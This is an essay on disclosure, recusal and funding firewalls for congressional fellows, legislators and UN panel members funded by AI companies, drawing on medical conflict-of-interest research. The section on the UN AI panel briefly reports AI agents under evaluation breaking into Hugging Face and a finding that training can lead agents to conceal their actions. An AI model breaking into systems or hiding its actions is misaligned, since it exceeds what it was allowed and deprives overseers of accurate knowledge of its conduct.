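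The totals don't suggest that publicity has driven the money away. The *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the database, lists $11.07 billion for 2018 and $13.18 billion for 2024. CMS's *Open Payments* lists $14.67 billion for 2025. Most of this is research funding. General payments, which cover meals, travel, speaking and consulting, rose from $3.12 billion in 2018 to $3.92 billion in 2025. The 2025 breakdown is from PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026). Prices rose by about as much over those years, and the database has included nurses and other non-doctors since 2021, so general payments to doctors may have fallen slightly after inflation. The totals don't show what companies would have paid without the law.

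Publicity seems to deter doctors from taking small payments more than large ones. This is discouraging for the disclosure of AI companies' payments to officials, which are mostly large, such as a year's salary or a trip worth $1,700. But opponents, voters and reporters may use a published payment to attack an official. Patients seldom do this to their doctors, so embarrassment could deter officials more than doctors, though no one has measured whether it does.

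### Whether people discount the advice

Few patients use the information. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research finding that less than 5% of American adults knew about their own doctor's payments or had used the Open Payments website. Kanter and colleagues surveyed the same 1,388 adults in 2014, around the time of the first data release, and again in 2016. Trust in people's own doctors fell by 0.56 points, on a scale from 5 to 25, relative to states that already had public reports. The fall is small, and only 144 of the respondents lived in the comparison states.

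More troublingly, trust fell whether or not people knew their doctor had taken money. Trusting a doctor less is useful only if that doctor has a conflict. General suspicion penalises doctors who refuse every lunch as much as those who accept them all.

People also do a poor job of discounting biased advice when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. One participant estimated what a jar was worth and earned more for a closer estimate. Another, who had better information about the jar, gave advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. In half of the groups where the adviser gained from a high estimate, this was disclosed to the estimator.

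Advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed the conflict, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, so with disclosure advisers earned more and estimators earned less. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports the same result from a later experiment with Pittsburgh house prices. One explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something honest feel freer to do something less honest. In a follow-up, participants judged misleading advice as less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. Advisers may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, although a smaller group held back because they thought obvious exaggeration would fail.

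Disclosure can even make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers gained only if the other person picked the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser told them. People who were told trusted the advice less but felt that turning it down would amount to accusing the adviser of corruption. People were less likely to follow the bad advice when an outside source told them about the conflict privately, or when they could decide later or alone.

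None of these advisers could refuse their conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can. Their advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for a guess within ten of the right number. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the guess was too high. In the second and third, advisers could choose between that incentive and one that paid them for an accurate guess.

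| Result | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict unavoidable: advisers who gave biased advice | 33% | 67% |
| Conflict avoidable: advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| Conflict avoidable: advice at least 100 dots too high | 27% | 8% |
| Conflict avoidable: people who then guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |
| Third experiment, with university alumni: advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% |

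Disclosure doubled the share of biased advice in the first experiment and roughly halved the number of conflicts in the other two. In the second experiment, advisers who turned the conflict down earned less on average, and 74% of them gave an ethical reason for their choice. In the third, some advisers could choose whether to disclose, and the people they advised would learn if they had stayed silent. Of these advisers, 23% accepted the conflict, close to the share when disclosure was mandatory.

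Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such encouraging results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where the adviser is clearly lying, while bias in medicine is much harder to see. This objection applies to the dot experiments, because the advisers knew the right answer and that they would profit from a wrong one. An aide whom a nonprofit invites to tour AI companies may see the trip as simply educational and see no conflict of interest to avoid.

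The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could lower or raise bias, depending on whether advisers thought the norm was to put clients or themselves first. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, clients rated their advisers, and concern for those ratings kept advisers honest only when they did not have to disclose. A congressional office presumably expects fellows to put the public first, so there is reason to hope that disclosure would do less harm there than among strangers in a laboratory.

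The experiments suggest that timing matters. A fellow who has already taken a sponsored job can't avoid the conflict, so telling colleagues about it resembles the first dot experiment. A fellowship applicant, or an aide with an unanswered invitation to San Francisco, can still say no, so a rule that makes them name the funder before they accept is more likely to make a difference. It would also be better for colleagues to learn about the money from a register than from the fellow, because they would feel less pressure to show that they trust the fellow.

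### What Congress asks fellows to report

The House and Senate have different rules. Senate Rule 41, *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*, requires a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing, on form 41.4, to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must file form 41.6 for anyone who works more than four weeks on pay from outside the federal government, reporting who pays and how much when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves. People who work less than eight hours a week are exempt. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* confirms that these reports are public and that fellows paid $150,160 a year or more in 2025 must also file a personal financial disclosure.

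The House has no equivalent. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) and five other groups asked for one in a letter to House members (*Congress*, 2016), pointing out that the House already made staff disclose sponsored travel and negotiations for private jobs. Tim Stretton repeated the request some years later in testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress (*POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*).

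House rules still appear not to require public disclosure of who pays a fellow. The House Ethics Committee's *Highlights of the House Ethics Rules* (2026) tells offices to carry out a "conflicts analysis" based on who pays the fellow, but lists no form to file and no register. It is a summary, so a requirement could exist elsewhere, but it does describe the travel filings in detail, including a request for approval at least 30 days before a sponsored trip. An aide's three-day sponsored trip to Austin therefore leaves a fuller public record than a year-long fellowship in a House office paid for by an outside organization.

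### Missing forms

The Senate requires disclosure, but some of the forms are incomplete. POGO examined 2,014 Senate forms dating back to 1988. According to Stretton, about 16% of the forms from 1988 to 2016 did not name the source of the fellow's pay, and about 17% did not give the amount. POGO's follow-up, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, covered 442 reports from April 2016 to July 2018. About 14% of those omitted the source, and about 14% omitted the amount.

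POGO compared the Senate's files with the lists of former fellows that some programmes publish, and found that many fellows had no form at all. One programme had 87 alumni going back to 1974, slightly under half of whom had worked in Senate offices. POGO found no form for 76% of that group, or about 30 people. This figure may overstate how often offices broke the rule, since the alumni list starts 14 years earlier than the oldest forms POGO examined.

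The figures for the AAAS, whose AI fellows the five technology companies helped to fund in 2023, don't have this problem. Its directory showed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. Of those fellows, 42% had filed at least one of the two forms and 30% had filed both. The share filing both was higher in the final year, but it was still only half of the 26 Senate fellows, even though AAAS organises ethics sessions and says office staff help fellows with the forms. Stretton suggests that some fellows, sponsors and offices may not know the rules, perhaps partly because of turnover among congressional staff. One senator's office filed 82 reports between 1997 and 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, although alumni lists show it had fellows in 2009.

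Where the forms exist, they are useful. POGO used them to show that the American Nuclear Society had paid a Senate fellow $60,000 in the year the fellow worked on an energy bill that the society endorsed. But POGO learned of the fellow's work on the bill only because a senator publicly thanked the staff by name. Form 41.6 records who pays a fellow, but nobody has to report which bills the fellow works on. At the time, people also had to visit a Senate office in Washington to see the forms. Such a record is legally public, but few people outside the city will read it, and it may deter little more than the confidential reports that some states collected from drug companies did.

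### Google's summit in Chicago

State ethics rules can produce better records. For example, Google held a State Policy Summit for legislators at its Chicago offices on 20–22 October 2025 and offered to pay for their travel, meals and lodging. The first day covered AI, including AI for the public sector and model safety, the second covered energy and data centres, and the third covered online safety and privacy. A Portland public affairs firm asked the Oregon Government Ethics Commission whether Oregon legislators could accept the offer, and the commission answered in *Advice No. 25-645I* (2025).

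The commission started from the general rule that free travel, food and lodging are gifts subject to Oregon's gift limits. The state exempts reasonable expenses on an officially approved fact-finding mission, and the commission applied three tests.

1. The legislators had to be representing the state. The commission assumed that they would attend in their official capacity.
2. The trip had to count as fact-finding. Oregon's definition includes any activity with an educational purpose, as well as sharing best practices and building relationships between governments. The commission thought the summit appeared to qualify because it was educational and brought together legislators from different states.
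3. Somebody in authority had to approve the trip in writing. For legislators this means the Senate president, the House speaker, party leaders or a committee, so the commission left this step to them.

The second test did little to keep an interested company out. Oregon's definition requires the sponsor to be "directly and immediately associated with" the event or the place the officials visit. Google easily meets that requirement when it hosts an event in its own office. The requirement may well stop a company from paying for a trip to somewhere it has no connection with, but it favours a vendor that invites officials to hear about its own products. None of the three tests depends on whether the sponsor wants something from the people it is paying for.

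The agenda also listed a "social event" at Wrigley Field, the Chicago baseball stadium, though the exception for fact-finding trips does not cover entertainment. The firm said there would be no game, only a reception with food, drinks and a tour. The commission treated the reception as part of the permitted food expenses. It decided that even if the tour was entertainment, Oregon allows entertainment that is secondary to the main event, which here was the reception. A golf tournament would not have qualified, because entertainment that officials personally take part in doesn't count as secondary.

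Finally, the commission told each legislator to declare the total value of the expenses in an annual statement of economic interest, since it would exceed $50. Google was supposed to give them the figures in writing. After the trip, the same public affairs firm filed a short report under a Senate rule. It listed two participants, Senator Floyd Prozanski, with costs of $1,968.27, and Senator David Brock Smith, with costs of $1,701.03. No staff or relatives went.

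That is more than the public can learn about a fellow in the House of Representatives, but it leaves out most of what would help someone judge the trip. Each senator's expenses appear as a single sum, not broken down into flights, hotel and meals. The agenda lists topics and hours but no speakers, and there is no list of who sat with whom at the optional small dinners on the first evening. The report also does not connect the trip to any bill, so a reader must find out separately what the two senators later did on AI or data centres. Oregon's records cover only Oregon's participants.

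Reporters found some of the missing details. Jacobin's *Google Paid to Fete Key Lawmakers at a Secret Summit*, a story by the investigative outlet the Lever, used public records to report that hotel rooms cost up to $500 a night and that dozens of the lawmakers would soon consider bills affecting Google. This is the best argument for disclosure as a tool for investigators, because the records let outsiders describe an event that Google had not publicised. The records did not stop the two senators from going, and there is no sign that they changed how anyone received the senators' views.

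### Donors behind intermediaries

The Oregon documents name Google because Google paid the expenses itself. When money goes through an intermediary, disclosures usually don't name the original funder, sometimes because of careless paperwork. According to POGO, some Senate fellows listed "AAAS" as their source of pay when another organisation had paid them. AAAS places fellows for more than 30 partner organisations, which choose and pay them. Stretton describes one such mistake, which a careful clerk could have caught, where the money had come from IEEE-USA, an industry group for engineers that recommends policies to benefit its members.

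Accurate forms can also omit the original source of the money. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies sent four fellows to Congress in 2017 and 2018, and their forms correctly named the institute. The forms did not have to name the fellowship programme's sponsors, which included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. Similarly, if AAAS paid an AI fellow from a fund to which Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had contributed, the fellow's form would not have to name those companies. Readers know about the companies' 35% share in 2023 because AAAS told a reporter.

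Companies have a reason to fund sponsored travel through an intermediary. Under the 2026 House rules, a sponsor that employs or retains a federal lobbyist can generally pay for only one day of activities and one night's lodging. A sponsor without one can pay for up to four days in the United States. An AI company with lobbyists therefore can't take House staff on a three-day tour itself, but it can give money to a nonprofit that does.

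The Innovative Future Collective does not name its donors, but Shaw linked it to Google and Amazon through the companies' own lists of groups they fund. A citizen who starts from an aide's travel form would have to guess which companies to check, and a donor that publishes no such list would stay hidden.

Google and Amazon may have given general support that wasn't tied to a trip, and nonprofits often object to naming donors for that reason. The objection is somewhat reasonable for a large charity with thousands of supporters, but less so for a small group whose main activity is taking officials to meet companies like its funders.

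### What a useful register would record

POGO published each fellow's stipend, length of service and supervising office when it ran its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019, and Stretton says this was no undue burden. Cost is a fairer objection to Open Payments, since Cheng and colleagues cite an official estimate that compliance costs companies $180 million a year. A register for Congress would be far smaller, as even AAAS's regular programme had only about 270 fellows in 2023.

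Reporting would have to be compulsory. Many countries let doctors opt out of their payment databases, and in the United Kingdom companies name the recipient for only about 55% of what they give, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest*. Someone would also have to follow up on missing entries. CMS imposed no fines over Open Payments in the 2025 financial year, but it contacted 1,211 companies about their reports, and companies corrected or updated 2,170 records as a result. It also gives doctors 45 days to check entries about themselves before publication, and a similar review period would protect officials from errors.

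The register should be online and searchable, and the first entry should be due before the official accepts the money. The fields below address gaps in the Senate, House and Oregon records, and no existing form covers all of them.

| Field | What it would let a reader do |
|---|---|
| Official's name, office and role, with a permanent identifier | Follow one person across jobs without having to match names |
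| Original funders, and each one's share of the programme's money | See the companies behind an intermediary such as AAAS |
| Intermediary that ran the programme | Compare everything one organisation has arranged |
| Amount, divided into pay, travel, lodging, meals and entertainment | Tell a modest trip from a lavish one with the same total |
| Dates of the offer, the acceptance, and the work or trip | Check the timing against bills and draft rules |
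| Subjects taught, and bills or rules the official works on | Spot a fellow working on the funder's business |
| Funder's lobbying, contracts and pending cases on those subjects | Judge how much the funder stands to gain |
| Who chose the official, the speakers and the content | Test a funder's statement that it had no say |
| Speakers, hosts and other officials present | Find out whether critics of the industry took part |
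| Previous employer, and any job with a funder afterwards | Look for officials who go on to work for a sponsor |

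## Recusal: keeping funded people off the matters their funders care about

Even a complete register would only show that a fellow was working on a funder's business. Recusal would prevent that work by keeping people out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest. Both chambers of Congress already have such a rule for fellows, and federal agencies have their own rules, backed by criminal law.

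### What Congress forbids

POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* quotes the Senate Ethics Manual, which requires a Senate fellow to stay away from "issues related to the interest of the individual company or industry" that provides the money. The senator must monitor this, and both must avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* gives the example of a fellow who can't work on federal tax policy for small businesses because the fellow's sponsor is interested in it. The committee doesn't consider whether the sponsor would make money, so the sponsor's interest in the subject seems to be enough. The committee adds that the rule may keep a fellow out of some committees or offices altogether. However, its quotation of the manual in this example has "entity" where POGO's has "company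 or industry". That may be shorthand, but a ban on work that interests one company is narrower than a ban on work that interests its industry.

In June 1990, the House Ethics Committee told members not to give fellows duties that result in "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization", in a letter reprinted in its *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022). The letter is based on a 1977 reform, when a House commission concluded that private money should not pay for the House's official business. Fellowships are an exception, provided they mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Somebody outside the congressional office must run the programme, and members may not raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices. Staff on loan from federal, state or local government are exempt.

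The House rule is harder to apply in advance. Read literally, it would let a fellow draft an audit requirement that costs the sponsor money but not an exemption that saves it money, and nobody knows on the fellow's first day which one a bill will contain. A costly requirement might also help a large sponsor by hurting its smaller competitors.

Neither rule covers a fellow who hopes for a job with the sponsor. The Senate Ethics Committee requires staff to recuse themselves from matters that affect a prospective employer, but the formal requirement applies only to staff paid at least three-quarters of a senator's salary, and only once they are considering an actual offer.

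### What the executive branch forbids

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal agency officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an employer and a prospective employer count as the official's own. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if a colleague makes the final decision. A "particular matter" can be a contract, an investigation or a regulation aimed at an identifiable group, such as developers of large AI models, but not broad policy that affects many different interests.

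The statute also applies to people on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the 1970 law behind many outside appointments. Universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits can lend staff under the act, but companies can't. Because borrowed staff usually remain employees of the lender, the lender's financial interests count as theirs. Ethics regulations make an exception for people on leave from a university, who may work on general rules that affect their university the same way they affect others.

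The recusal rules don't cover donors to an institution that lends staff to the government. When Georgetown University lent Ben Buchanan to the Biden White House, the rules treated Georgetown's finances as his employer's, but not the finances of the charity that funded his research centre. So even if he followed every ethics rule, his compliance doesn't answer Senator Ted Cruz's complaint, reported by the Washington Examiner, that fellows on such loans were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders".

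A separate impartiality regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers ties that leave an official with no money at stake. Officials should generally stay out of a matter if one of the parties employed them in the past year and a reasonable person would question their impartiality. But this part of the regulation applies to matters with specific parties, such as a contract or an enforcement case. A former Google employee would have to be careful about a purchase from Google but could usually help write a regulation for all AI developers. The regulation also encourages officials to ask an ethics adviser about other circumstances that might raise doubts about their impartiality.

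Agencies can set both restrictions aside. Under the statute, the agency can issue a written waiver if the financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the person's work. For members of advisory committees, it can also issue one if the need for their expertise outweighs the potential conflict. Under the impartiality regulation, the agency weighs its need for the official against the risk that people will doubt the decision. In that sense, the executive branch already accepts that experts with conflicts are sometimes worth having, as long as an official approves the exception.

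### Conflicted members of medical committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long used such waivers. Its advisory committees are panels of outside experts who vote on questions about particular drugs, and many of the experts have worked for drug companies. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of 16 of these committees between 2001 and 2004 (*JAMA*, 2006). At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict. Overall, 28% of committee members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1% of members were recused.

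Lurie and colleagues then recounted the votes on specific drugs without the members who had conflicts. At most meetings the margin became less favourable to the drug, but the majority never changed sides. This suggests that conflicts among voters seldom decide the result. But the recount removes only the votes of the members with conflicts, and not those of anyone they persuaded during the discussion, so the study can't show what the committee would have decided without them there.

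In a 2014 study in the *Milbank Quarterly*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter used a larger set of records, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of FDA drug committees over 15 years. Members whose only financial ties were to the company whose drug was under review had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members with no ties. For members who had served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97. If members without ties voted for the company half the time, these two groups would have done so 60% and 83% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no bias towards the company.

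The last result seems only partly reassuring about fellows whose pay comes from several rival AI companies. An FDA vote is about one company's product, so a member who also works for its competitors has reasons to lean either way. But in a vote on whether AI developers need outside audits, most of the funders would be on the same side. Pham-Kanter's result supports mixed funding on issues where the funders disagree, such as open models, but offers little support for it on rules they would all like to weaken. Her study also can't rule out that companies hired experts who already liked their drugs. In that case, recusal would still change the vote, but by removing an opinion the expert already held rather than an effect of the money.

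Recusal can also change the outcome by shrinking the committee. In the earlier nine-member example, sponsors had made three members 60% likely to support an exemption, which raised its chance of passing from 50% to 58%. Suppose those three step aside and the other six are each 50% likely to support it.

- If it still needs five votes, it passes 11% of the time.
- If it needs a majority of those voting, it passes 34% of the time, because a tie defeats it.
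- If three neutral replacements vote, it passes 50% of the time.

Only replacing the recused person restores the original odds. The other two methods replace a modest bias towards the vendor with a larger one against it. That may be acceptable if wrongly keeping the status quo is safer than wrongly changing it.

The broadest summary of the evidence is a 2020 review in *The BMJ* by Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues. They found that documents recommended a drug or device 26% more often when their authors had financial conflicts than when they had none.

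| Kind of document | Number compared | Ratio of favourable recommendations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

None of the four kinds gives a clear result alone, since each interval includes 1, but all four estimates are in the same direction and the combined estimate is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratios for guidelines and committees are similar, and both are much lower than the ratio for opinion pieces. Writing as a group may weaken the effect of a conflict, though the estimate for opinion pieces is too imprecise to be sure. Like Lurie's and Pham-Kanter's studies, the review compares people with and without conflicts.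 It doesn't test what happens when an institution adopts a recusal rule.

### A Senate fellow assigned to AI bills

An imaginary fellow in a senator's office can illustrate how the Senate rule would affect an AI fellowship. The fellow is paid through a scientific society, and five AI companies supply about a third of the programme's money, as with the first AAAS cohort. The fellow has five ordinary tasks, similar to those Kiri Wagstaff described from Senator Kelly's office.

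| Task | If the rule covers the funders' industry | If it covers only the individual funders |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse another senator's AI safety bill | Barred | Barred, since the bill would regulate the funders |
| Draft an audit requirement for large developers | Barred | Barred, for the same reason |
| Meet companies and consumer groups about the bill and summarise their views | Barred | Barred, since the summary shapes the senator's view of the funders' business |
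| Check the wording on diagnostic software in a health bill | Probably barred | Depends on whether any funder sells such software |
| Teach colleagues to use a chatbot | Probably allowed, as it isn't a policy issue | Same, but looks bad if the chatbot is a funder's |

The narrower reading barely helps the fellow, because the funders include some of the largest companies in the industry and almost any AI bill will affect them. The rule also sets no minimum share of funding, so it applies even though the companies pay only a third. The fellow could still teach colleagues to use a chatbot and perhaps work on the health bill.

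A fellow funded by a drug company could avoid that company's drugs and still do useful work on, say, hospital staffing. AI is a general-purpose technology, so its sellers have an interest in bills on health, schools, defence, policing and electricity supply. Big vendors also sell cloud computing, advertising or chips, so they have an interest in competition law, privacy and export controls too. A strict recusal rule therefore leaves a fellow funded by an AI company with less to work on as AI gains more uses.

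An office can avoid the problem by treating the scientific society as the only sponsor. The society sells no AI, so all five tasks become permissible unless it has its own policy interests in them. The first three tasks are therefore permissible only if the donors don't also count as sponsors. The Senate Ethics Committee refers to a fellow "paid by" an outside entity or accepting its expenses, which doesn't clearly settle whether donors count. The manual's phrase about the company or industry "providing such funding" fits the donors better.

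The first AAAS fellows worked on AI legislation. It is unclear whether their offices treated AAAS as the sponsor, got advice from the committee or never considered the rule. Offices take on AI fellows to get help with AI, and the senator responsible for enforcing the rule would lose that help by enforcing it.

### The Sandia fellow

Before AI, other fields also had public staff paid by organizations with a stake in their work. From 2015 to 2016, a scientist from Sandia National Laboratories worked as a fellow for the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which has authority over policy for the national laboratories, including Sandia. Sandia paid the fellow $124,000. Sandia works mainly on nuclear weapons, and at the time a subsidiary of the arms maker Lockheed Martin ran it for the government on a budget of $2.9 billion a year.

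In April 2016 Senator Maria Cantwell thanked the fellow by name for work on a large energy bill, which passed both chambers. The bill did not mention Sandia, but it referred several times to the national laboratories and had provisions to modernize and secure the electricity grid, an area in which Sandia claimed "a key role". POGO admitted that the fellow might have avoided everything connected with Sandia, and that outsiders couldn't know. It objected to the appearance of a conflict, which the Senate rule also forbids.

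Sandia's spokesman said that the laboratory sent fellows only when Congress asked for them, and that they "never work on specific programs or issues that affect the labs". But a former Sandia fellow on a House committee had written in a 2009 report that one reason to send people to Congress was the benefit of having an employee who could "translate the political landscape into opportunities for the lab". The two statements are compatible if fellows stay off Sandia's business while in Congress and afterwards use what they learned there. Neither congressional rule on fellows' duties would prevent that.

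POGO found a more troubling case in the office of Senator Lamar Alexander. UT-Battelle, the contractor that manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had kept at least one fellow in his office every year since 2006. In 2015, Alexander led a successful effort to exempt the national laboratories from a law that increased oversight of federal spending on computer systems. At the time, UT-Battelle was paying a fellow in his office $168,000 a year, and the fellow's own profile mentioned co-writing legislation on science and energy. This doesn't show that the fellow worked on the exemption, and Alexander had his own reasons to help Oak Ridge, which is in Tennessee, the state he represented.

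IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, sponsored a fellow in Senator Bob Casey's office who wanted to work on climate change and helped with a bill on refuelling stations for clean vehicles. POGO considered this a breach, because the association had recommended very similar policies. Casey's office said it prohibited fellows from outside government from working on any issue that could conflict with their sponsor. Under that rule, a fellow whose sponsor has opinions on most of energy policy can't work on most of it, and a group of AI companies would have opinions on many more issues.

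### POGO's own fellowship

Stretton recommends the terms of POGO's own congressional fellowship as the "gold standard". Fellows agreed in writing not to work on anything that would benefit POGO directly or indirectly, or give it an undue advantage. Finalists had to disclose the organisations they were affiliated with so that conflicts could be prevented, and some fellows had to sell assets or recuse themselves from particular work. While a fellow was in Congress, POGO discussed only employment matters with them, such as pay and administration.

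The limit on contact is the most useful of these for AI fellowships because it applies whatever the fellow is working on. A company that never talks to its fellow can't ask for a favour or get early news of a draft. But the fellow would still know who was paying and might hope for a job there.

The no-benefit agreement is harder to judge. POGO campaigns for government oversight in general, so a strict reader could say that almost any work for an oversight committee benefits it. Presumably POGO meant benefits to the organisation itself, not to its causes. That distinction is sensible for a group that sells nothing, but an AI vendor could use it to claim that a rule helping the whole industry didn't benefit the vendor in particular.

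### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The United Nations faced the same problem in 2026 with experts who assess AI for governments. In February, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, including a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The European Union, by contrast, excluded anyone employed by or under contract to an AI provider from the scientific panel that supports enforcement of its AI Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had argued that the EU had to avoid conflicts of interest on that panel because AI companies had invested so much in think tanks and universities that the EU could not "actively manage" them (ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*).

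Money was only one of the worries about the UN panel. Ukraine abstained from the vote on appointments, alleging that the Russian nominee's links to Russian institutions, which included managing a leading state-owned bank, created a potential conflict of interest (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

The UN relies on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest on its AI panel. At the panel's first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres told members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards" (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The United Nations' *FAQ* says that members serve in a personal capacity and must declare any financial, professional or personal tie that might create a conflict, but it does not mention recusal. The resolution that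 created the panel left its rules of procedure undefined because governments could not agree on them, whereas the UN's climate and biodiversity panels have a body of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts (Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*).

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report. Members had promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the report named the donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, thought this was not enough. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they pointed out that the report gave no amounts, no conditions and no declarations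 of members' interests. They wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal, but said that none of this was evidence of capture. They had connections of their own to declare, since Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the site that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network.

On September 21, the panel released a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts.

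The brief did not obviously favor the industry. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions. These findings don't settle the complaint, because a conflict of interest depends on people's circumstances rather than their conclusions, and criticism of one company may benefit people with money in another.

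Recusal would have been easy for this brief because it was about one incident at one company, and the 40-member panel could have managed without those who had ties to OpenAI, its funders or its rivals. But the panel's annual report covers all of AI, so members recused from anything that affects AI companies would have almost nothing left to do. For work that broad, the more important decision is whom to appoint. The UN had more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, so it probably could have found 40 qualified people who did not work for AI companies, though they might have known less about the newest systems.

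### Experts who inform but don't decide

The usual objection to strict recusal is that it removes the people who know most. Lisa Rosenbaum raised it in medicine, where she worried that panels would choose members mainly for being free of conflicts. The objection is more serious in AI, because much of the knowledge is inside companies. The same is true in a congressional office that took on a fellow because nobody else there understood the subject. If a rule moves the fellow to other work, the office is as dependent on lobbyists as before.

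Stretton answers that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to provide free labour, and wants Congress to pay for more expert staff. This fits the rules, since the House letter also treats fellowships as education, but it does little to help an office that needs to understand a bill this month.

A better reply is that funded experts can inform an office without drafting rules or making decisions. Permanent staff would write the questions, and the fellow would answer in writing. Staff could show the answers to an independent expert or a consumer group, and somebody else would write the clause. In the imaginary Senate office, the fellow could then explain how an audit of an AI model works but could not draft the audit requirement or recommend how to vote on it. The Senate would have to change its rule, which bars work on the subject altogether. In federal agencies, an expert with a financial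 interest would usually need a waiver, because giving advice counts as taking part in the matter.

The compromise gives up some of the protection. The economics course changed judges' rulings although nobody on it drafted their opinions, and most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought industry influences AI policy mainly by shaping which problems officials discuss. Someone who only answers questions can still do a lot to frame the issue. Written questions and a second opinion reduce that risk, but only if the office has someone who can tell a good answer from one that suits the funder. A large committee or a federal agency may well have such a person, but a senator's office whose only technologist is on loan for a year probably doesn't.

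## Funding firewalls, gift bans and public money

A strict recusal rule leaves fellows funded by AI companies with little AI work to do. A funding firewall lets them work on AI legislation and tries to block the companies' influence instead. The companies still pay, but they can't choose the fellows, their training or the offices where they work. AAAS and the companies that funded its first AI fellows pointed to such a firewall in their defence in 2023.

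### The parts of a firewall

People use the word for at least six arrangements, and a programme can have some of them without the others.

| Part | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled money: several funders pay into one fund | A debt to one particular giver | Interests the funders share, such as avoiding audits |
| No earmarking: funders can't tie money to a subject, person or place | Steering the programme towards the funder's business | The choice of which organisations get money at all |
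| Independent choice of people and offices | Planting a friendly candidate where it matters | Applicants who already share the funder's outlook |
| Independent control of content | Sales talk, and lessons that leave out rivals or critics | Habits of thought that the teachers and the funder share |
| No contact during the placement | Requests for favours, early news of a draft | Knowing who pays, and hoping for a job there |
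| Secure renewal: long grants the funder can't withdraw | Fear of losing the money partway through | The wish to win the next grant |

Most of these rules protect fellows and students, but the last concerns the intermediary. Staff at a nonprofit that needs a donor to renew its funding can know without being told that an outspoken lecturer could make renewal less likely. They may invite someone milder instead, which would not break any rule on selection or content.

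Pooling weakens this pressure only when the funders disagree. Suppose five companies each pay 7% of a programme's budget. If one withdraws, the programme can probably carry on, but if a fellow's work annoys all five, the programme could lose 35% of its budget. A cap on each donor's share has the same weakness, because four vendors could still fund the whole programme under a 25% limit. A cap on the vendors' combined share would protect the programme better.

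### Rules for sponsored medical courses

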